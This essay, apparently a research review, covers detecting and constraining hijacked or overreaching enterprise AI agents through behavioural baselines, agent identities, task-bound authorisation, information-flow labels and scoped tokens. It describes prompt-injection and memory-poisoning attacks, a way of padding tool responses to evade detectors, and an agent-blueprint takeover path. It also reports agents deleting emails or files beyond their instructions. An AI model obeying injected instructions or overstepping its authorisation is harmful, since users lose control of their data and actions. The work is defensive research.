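Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the hospital agent and on one that routes purchase requests through a car manufacturer's departments. For each agent they generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs followed unfamiliar paths, for example because a tool's response contained malicious instructions. The other half followed familiar paths with the wrong content, such as a service purchase sent to the equipment division.

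TraceAegis was tested with five different language models inside it. The published precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with a test of 300 abnormal and 300 normal runs. The false-positive rates below are calculated from those figures, assuming that split.

| Model | Hospital: anomalies found | Hospital: normal runs flagged | Purchasing: anomalies found | Purchasing: normal runs flagged |
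|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 3% | 93% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97% | 8% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97% | 9% | 93% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94% | 16% | 86% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 36% | 71% | 22% |

The choice of model thus greatly affected false alarms, even though the learned structure came from the same kind of records. In the purchasing test, TraceAegis found all 150 unfamiliar paths with every model. Nearly all its difficulty there was with familiar paths that had the wrong content. It found 130 of these with DeepSeek-V3 but only 64 with Gemma.

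The models found more anomalies with TraceAegis than without it, but sometimes raised more false alarms. Without TraceAegis, GPT-OSS found 78 per cent of the hospital anomalies and flagged about 2 per cent of normal runs. Splitting paths into units was the most important part of the method. Removing this step lowered the F1 score from 0.95 to 0.50 with GPT-OSS and from 0.97 to 0.76 with DeepSeek-V3.

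The researchers also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities in five stages. A red team hid instructions in a configuration file, which made the agent write its report before it had finished checking the code. TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 altered sequences. Liu and colleagues call this 94.3 per cent accuracy, but it is recall, which does not measure how many legitimate runs the system would flag.

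All three agents follow largely fixed workflows, so these results support the first view only for narrow jobs. An assistant that can combine dozens of tools may have no stable levels for a baseline to learn. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) also points out that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario. A company with 50 kinds of agent might have to collect 50 sets of runs known to be safe.

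Mistakes in those sets could last because, by design, additional runs can reveal new relations between tools but cannot remove ones that TraceAegis has already learned. If an attacker's run enters the history as normal, later legitimate activity will not push it out, whereas the run would eventually drop out of a 14-day baseline.

### Rare attacks and unfamiliar tools

Half of the runs in the TraceAegis test were abnormal, far more than a company would normally see, so Axelsson's base-rate problem applies. With DeepSeek-V3's hospital results, 97 per cent of alerts are real when half of the runs are attacks. That share falls to 37 per cent when 2 per cent of runs are attacks, and to 3 per cent when one run in 1,000 is an attack. Even at a false-positive rate of 3.3 per cent, 300 legitimate runs a day would use up a budget of ten false alerts.

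Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined 11 evaluations, including the one for TraceAegis, and found that none varied the share of attacks. They then tested their own detectors, most of which learned from labelled examples of hijacked and harmless sessions. Those detectors are therefore not UEBA baselines, but they use similar features.

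One baseline combined the number of calls to each tool with ten measures of behaviour, such as session length. It gave a hijacked session a higher score than a harmless one 88 per cent of the time. But if 2 per cent of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every real one. It flagged 12 per cent of ordinary harmless sessions and 39 per cent of harmless sessions designed to be difficult. An authorised agent with an unusual task may be closer to the difficult sessions than to the ordinary ones.

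Unfamiliar tools caused even more false alarms. A neural network that read the sequence of calls flagged 4.5 per cent of harmless sessions when it recognised every tool, but 73.7 per cent when the researchers hid all the tool names. Training it with a random fifth of the names hidden kept the rate between 5 and 7 per cent. A company that often connects its agents to new tools has good reason to ask a vendor for test results with tool names hidden.

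Abbasi and colleagues also trained detectors on one benchmark, AgentDrift, and tested them on another, AgentDojo. None did better than chance, although one was nearly perfect on each benchmark when trained on that benchmark. It had mostly learned to recognise the wording each benchmark's creators used. A detector that works well on one company's agents may therefore not work well on another's.

Some of the behavioural signals were also easy to manipulate. Hijacked AgentDrift sessions tended to contain short tool responses. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each response that contained the attack, recall fell from 77 to 3 per cent for the first detector and from 68 per cent to zero for the neural network. They did not check whether the longer attacks would still have fooled the agent.

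A monitor that had not been trained on either benchmark did better on AgentDojo. It uses a language model to judge whether each action serves a goal that the user did not set, so it compares actions with the current request rather than with the agent's history. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88 per cent of hijacked sessions and 4 per cent of harmless ones. At a 2 per cent attack rate, about a third of its alerts would be real, compared with about one in 19 on AgentDrift.

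Much of the newer research has moved in that direction. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies, nine of them on anomaly detection. Two learned their criteria mainly from features of earlier runs, one to find failed runs and the other to find hidden malicious behaviour. A third looked for agents stuck in a loop, which requires no record of earlier runs. The other six judged the agent's actions in context, for example against its task or safety requirements, though one also used learned deviations. Only four of the nine could give a result while the agent was still running.

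*TrajAD* (2026) trains a language model to check each step of a run and stop the agent before the next step if something looks wrong. The agent can then return to the faulty step instead of starting again. Abbasi and colleagues note that *TrajAD*'s tests covered procedural errors, not attacks, so the results do not show how well it would recognise an intruder.

Checking one run at a time can also miss attacks that span sessions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes an attack in which a document corrupts an agent's long-term memory and influences an unrelated session weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point. Chu found no benchmark that tests such attacks among the 116 papers surveyed. Good results on single runs are little evidence that a baseline would detect them.

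### What security teams report

Surveys offer some evidence of how well agent baselines work in companies, but they only record opinions. The vendor Abnormal AI asked security professionals how well their organisations could establish and maintain normal patterns for AI agents. In *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*, Geller (2026) reports that 46 per cent said their organisations could not. Pogorelec says this group answered "not at all effective", and that about two in five respondents answered "very" or "extremely" effective.

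Yet about 72 per cent said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. If the same people answered both questions, at least 18 per cent must have given both answers, because 72 per cent and 46 per cent add up to 118 per cent.

The answers can be consistent with each other. Non-human identities include backup accounts and links between applications, which can behave far more regularly than an agent. A security team might be confident about hundreds of such accounts but not know what to expect from its new agents. "Better prepared" is also a comparison, so it could describe a team that is poor at both.

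The coverage figures make respondents' confidence harder to explain. Pogorelec reports that 76.2 per cent of respondents kept baselines for people's sign-ins, but only about half kept them for each kind of software identity: agents, service accounts and links between applications. Some teams may rely instead on fixed restrictions, such as the address list that protected Okta, and others may be overconfident. The survey did not compare the answers with alert records or the results of test attacks, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

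Respondents were also unusually sharply divided over agents. If 46 per cent chose the lowest answer and about 40 per cent chose one of the two highest, only about 14 per cent chose anything in between. Some may have been thinking of a fixed workflow and others of a general assistant.

The sponsor, Abnormal AI, has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *The Attack Surface That Grew Before Anyone Was Tracking It* advertises baselines for "every user, application, and agent". The company can promote that product with the findings that many companies lack agent baselines and that 43 per cent expect agents to be their largest investment in behavioural monitoring over the next two years.

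Many companies may struggle to build baselines for agents, whichever product they choose. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions*, 52 per cent of respondents said agents at least sometimes inherit access intended for people or other systems, which can leave an agent without a separate history to build a baseline from.

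## What besides behaviour can show that access is authorised?

An analyst who knows which agent acted, for whom, on what task and where the data went can often judge a burst of activity without comparing it with past behaviour. Baselines contain little of this information, so a company has to supply it by other means. Most of these are access controls, which allow or refuse an action, rather than UEBA or DLP detectors. Researchers therefore measure how many attacks the controls stop and how many legitimate tasks they disrupt, not how many false alerts they prevent.

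Suppose the engineer's agent reads its 4,000 files and writes a summary in the project team's folder. An hour later, it starts sending the same files to an address that nobody at the company recognises. The engineer may have told it to, a thief may be using its token, or one of the files may have contained instructions that misled it.

| Information | Reading the files and writing the summary | Sending the files to the unknown address |
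|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent acted for the engineer | Usually the same, even if a thief has the token |
| Task | Fits the supplier search | Fits nothing the engineer asked for, unless the request mentioned it |
| Data labels | Everyone who can open the folder may read the files | The recipient may not read the files |
| Limits set in advance | Within the agent's allowance | Blocked, or held until somebody approves it |

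### An identity for each agent

In Entra Agent ID, which Microsoft now offers to all its customers, a developer creates a blueprint, a template for agents with a common purpose. Each agent made from the blueprint has its own identity and permissions, but the credentials belong to the blueprint. A company can also name a sponsor for each agent, so an analyst has somebody to ask about an alert.

When an agent works on behalf of a signed-in user, it has only the permissions that the two have in common:

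effective permissions = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions

An agent with permission only for the archive cannot open a budget folder, even at the request of an engineer who can open both.

In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a series for the security company Red Canary, Graeber staged an example in May 2026 in which an agent emailed an outside address on Graeber's behalf. The mail log recorded both the agent's identity and Graeber's. When several users share an agent, a UEBA system needs a separate baseline for each user, and it could use entries like these to keep one.

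Graeber still needed three logs to reconstruct the event. The mail log listed one of Microsoft's own network addresses, while the other two contained the true address. No log had a field for the type of sign-in, so Graeber inferred from two other fields that the agent had acted for a user.

In another staged case, an agent working alone added a new password to a blueprint other than its own. The audit log wrongly described the agent as "notAgentic" and contained no network address, so Graeber had to match the entry to other logs by its time and the agent's ID. Even the combined logs left open whether the cause was prompt injection, a stolen blueprint password or a compromised owner's account. (The product was still in preview then, and Microsoft may since have corrected the log.)

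Some agents also use credentials that belong neither to them nor to the people they work for. Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, warns that an agent does not necessarily act as the identity that started it. If a log records only one of these identities, an investigator can pursue the wrong person.

Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) demonstrates how an attacker can use a blueprint to take over a subsidiary's whole directory. The attacker controls the account of someone who administers agents at the parent company, and uses it to add a password to the blueprint. With that password, the attacker can sign in as any agent made from the blueprint, including one that helps the subsidiary's employees regain access to their accounts. This agent can issue temporary sign-in codes, so the attacker issues one for the subsidiary's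 most powerful administrator and uses it to take control of the directory. The subsidiary's logs would attribute the code to a legitimate agent.

The subsidiary could not have removed the attacker's password, because only the publisher of the blueprint manages its credentials. Datadog Security Labs recommends limiting who can add credentials, replacing passwords with certificates and withholding dangerous permissions from agents, but it reports no test of how much these measures help. Microsoft's baselines for these identities might reveal such a takeover, but in July 2026 Datadog quoted a Microsoft notice that all of the company's risk detections for agents were offline.

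A company can make a stolen token harder to use by tying it to a secret key that stays with the agent. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, built such tokens, and the test server refused them when the sender lacked the right key. This would stop a thief who had copied only the token. It would not stop an attacker who controlled the agent's computer or hid instructions in a file the agent read, because the real agent would then send the request with its own key.

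### A record of the task

OAuth, the usual standard for delegated tokens, grants permission for a type of action. A bank can check a token to see whether an agent may transfer money, but the token does not normally specify how much or to whom. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, a system that instead checks each action against the user's request.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. Each bank's server receives the request and uses a language model to translate it into the exact calls it should expect. Chase's server expects one payment to Citi, for the balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot invent a different figure. If the balance is $400, Chase's server allows a payment of $100 but asks the user to approve a payment of $101 or one to a different recipient.

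For the supplier search, the archive's server would expect the agent to search the archive, read the matching files and write a summary, whether that took 40 reads or 4,000. Nothing in the request implies an upload to an unknown address, so the upload would need the engineer's approval. It would need approval even if a file had misled the agent, because the servers would have determined the expected actions before the agent opened that file.

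Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing the recipient of a payment. PAuth sent all 634 calls to the user for approval. With the tasks' original wording, 71 of the 100 ran without interruption, and all 100 did once the researchers had made the wording precise. One vague request was to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels", which does not specify the channels a server should accept.

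The translation cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task on average, depending on the model. A larger obstacle is that every server has to support the system. Also, only 26 of the tasks needed five or more tool calls, so the results provide little evidence about a search through thousands of files.

Sharma and colleagues encourage having the agent make a vague request precise before submitting it. But an agent that has already read a malicious file could write the attacker's address into the rewritten request. PAuth relies on the user to review each task carefully before submission, which a busy engineer might not do.

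*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses a less exact record of the task but also checks where important details came from. The agent declares a purpose for each tool call, and AgentCap issues a short-lived token if the policy allows that purpose. In the example bank policy, a transfer token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

A misled agent can declare a false purpose, so AgentCap also checks the source of any detail that the policy marks as sensitive. For example, it refuses a payment call if the recipient appears only in a document that the agent has read, and not in the user's request or another trusted source. For the engineer's agent, this check would refuse an address taken from a file in the archive but accept one that the engineer had typed. It could therefore distinguish a misled agent from one following instructions, even though both would have the same identity in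 the log.

On AgentDojo, the benchmark of hijacked agents that Abbasi and colleagues also used, AgentCap changed the results as follows:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in completed tasks when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 percentage points |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 percentage points |

Some of the remaining attacks only changed the agent's written answer, which AgentCap does not check. Others used details that the policy did not protect. The researchers wrote a policy for each type of work from the descriptions of its tools and tasks, and a company would have to do the same. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the system.

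An agent may also exceed its task when nobody is attacking it. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that is asked only to suggest which emails to delete, but deletes some itself. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of this kind and ran each with 24 combinations of model, settings and software. The agents went beyond their instructions in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs.

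The rate was higher under ordinary pressures (23.5 per cent) than when the agent met malicious instructions (17.6 per cent). The tasks came from cases in which an agent had already overstepped, so 19.2 per cent is not an estimate for everyday work. The sandbox also deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible. The result still shows that a written instruction is not enough unless something outside the agent enforces it.

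Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the others. The researchers did not assign agents to consult or not, so the questions may not have caused the difference. Some tasks may make an agent both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep.

### Labels that follow the data

A company with no record of the task can still check what data leaves and where it goes. Content-based DLP does this by inspecting the text. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company's gateway that examines requests before they reach outside AI providers, using fixed patterns and a model trained to recognise sensitive data in context. Depending on the policy for each use, the gateway blocks the request, removes the sensitive parts or replaces them with realistic substitutes. According to the paper, detection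 is probabilistic and its accuracy varies with the type of data.

Summaries are a particular problem for this method because the agent's summary could reveal that a supplier has agreed to cut its prices without repeating any phrase, number or confidentiality marking from the files. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini tended to tone down sensitive sentences when it paraphrased them, and that the best of the traditional classifiers and open language models tested had an F1 score of only 0.53. The study is indirect evidence about trade secrets because it concerns taboo language, and milder wording may not make a summary of a confidential contract any less confidential.

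Information-flow control avoids this problem by tracing where data came from instead of reading it. Each file has a label that lists who may read it. Anything made from several files gets a label with only the people who may read all of them:

R(summary) = R(file 1) ∩ R(file 2) ∩ … ∩ R(file 4,000)

where R is the set of permitted readers. An agent may send the summary only if every recipient is in R(summary), a rule that *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls "permitted flow". The number of files the agent reads has no direct effect. If everyone with access to the team folder may read all 4,000 files, the agent can save the summary there. It cannot send the summary, or even one of the files, to the unknown address.

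*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies these labels to the command line, where an agent can run almost any program. It runs each command in a sandbox, an isolated space with controlled connections to the rest of the computer. It tracks which files the command opens, combines their labels and checks the result before letting a network request out. It holds back changes to files until the command has finished, so a user can still reject them. It also stores the combined label with any file the command writes, so the summary stays restricted even if another session opens it a week later.

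The researchers tried 19 prompt-injection attacks on an agent that used Flowsh. None succeeded, even when they let the attacker control everything the model wrote after it had read the malicious text.

Sometimes a company does want to send restricted files outside, perhaps to a law firm. Kim and colleagues describe a looser policy that allows this when only trusted material has influenced the agent's decision. The engineer could use it to send one known contract. The policy would no longer allow the transfer after the agent had read 4,000 files if outsiders had written any of them.

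Labels can also become too strict. Suppose that 3,990 of the files are open to all 200 engineers, but only the engineer and four managers may read the other ten. Only those five people may then read the summary, even if it contains nothing from the ten files, so the agent can't save it in the team folder. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) explains that such caution is needed because nobody can trace precisely which inputs affected a language model's output, so it is safest to assume that all of them did.

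As restricted data passes from one task to the next, more of the agent's work becomes restricted. Researchers call this label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in groups of agents that shared tasks of 20 tool calls, and measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

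In groups of five agents with four sensitive calls, sending messages through a central agent raised the share by about five percentage points compared with sending them directly between the agents that needed them. Giving the sensitive calls to particular agents reduced the share, but no arrangement reliably prevented labels from spreading. The simulation used no language model or real documents, so it shows how labels spread under strict rules but not how much work a company would lose.

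The usual remedy is to let a person or a program remove labels that are stricter than necessary. Each removal risks releasing something confidential by mistake. Here, somebody would have to confirm that the engineer's summary contained nothing from the ten restricted files.

### Limits set before the agent starts

A company can also decide in advance what an agent may do, whatever the agent's reasons. To measure the effect of narrow permissions, Hagverdiyev gave five small language models tasks involving files, calendars, email and payments, then had them read text that contained malicious instructions. He recorded the next action each model requested and submitted the same request with different access tokens. One token had no limit on actions or files, and the others covered only the actions and resources that the task required.

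The server carried out harmful requests in 8.9 to 37.8 per cent of cases with the broad token, depending on the model, and in none with the narrow tokens. The models were misled just as often with the narrow tokens, but the server rejected the resulting harmful requests. Hagverdiyev points out that a correctly enforced limit should block them all, since the researcher had supplied the right permissions for every task. A company would first have to work out those permissions itself.

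A token for the supplier search might let the agent read the archive and write to one folder, but not send anything outside the company. That would stop the upload, whether a thief or a malicious file caused it. A thief could still read the archive, because the search requires that access. Hagverdiyev adds that such limits cannot catch harmful details within a permitted action, or a legitimate action that is repeated. In an earlier pilot, an agent made the same permitted payment twice.

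The checks can also have gaps. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested tokens that limited which files an agent could delete, and agents deleted no files outside those limits in 1,350 trials. Agents made 34 attempts to delete files through a symbolic link, a shortcut that appears to be inside the permitted folder but points outside it. The stricter check refused all of these attempts, but a simpler check of the file path approved them all.

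A cap on the number of files an agent may read has the same weakness as a high alert threshold, because a thief can use the whole allowance. A cap on exports is more useful because the search doesn't need to send anything outside. If an agent can send at most 20 files a day without approval, it needs 200 days to send 4,000. But it could pack all of them into one compressed file, which would count as a single export if the cap only counted files. The cap therefore also has to take into account the amount of data or the labels of the files inside.

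Time and usage limits can reduce the damage from misuse, but they cannot identify which calls are misuse. In a small controlled comparison, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested a version of their system that had only these limits, and it admitted eight calls before the allowance ran out. The complete system, which also checked the purpose and source of each request, blocked all three malicious calls in the scenario and let the legitimate work finish.

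Human approval can fill some of these gaps if requests are rare enough for people to give each one attention. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic as reporting that users approve about 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts and become less attentive as prompts accumulate. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the approval rate does not show how many dangerous ones users approved. Even so, these findings suggest that asking the engineer to approve each of 4,000 reads would achieve very little.

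Flowsh asks only when a command would break a rule about labels. Kim and colleagues compared it with a permissive sandbox that had to request approval for every action it could not guarantee was safe:

| Test | Fewer approvals per completed task | Fall in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 17 office-style tasks | 5.8 times | 7.9 percentage points |
| Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work | 22.5 times | 9.7 percentage points |

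With suitable labels, the engineer would see a prompt before the upload but not during the search. The prompt could state the destination and warn that the files were restricted, which is far easier to judge than a long command. This would not help if the engineer were the one stealing the files, so for bulk exports a company might require approval from the data's owner rather than the person using the agent.

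Isolation is the simplest way to keep an agent's activity apart from its user's. Fishbein suggests running the agent in a container or virtual machine, a separate environment on the same computer or elsewhere. Endpoint detection can then attribute processes there to the agent, and the agent cannot reach passwords stored on the rest of the machine. Fishbein bases this suggestion on alerts that attributed an agent's actions to users who did not know the agent had taken them, but does not report how many alerts there were before and after isolation.

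The benefit also depends on how the agent signs in. If it still uses the engineer's login inside the container, a UEBA system that monitors only the file server's log will raise the same alert.
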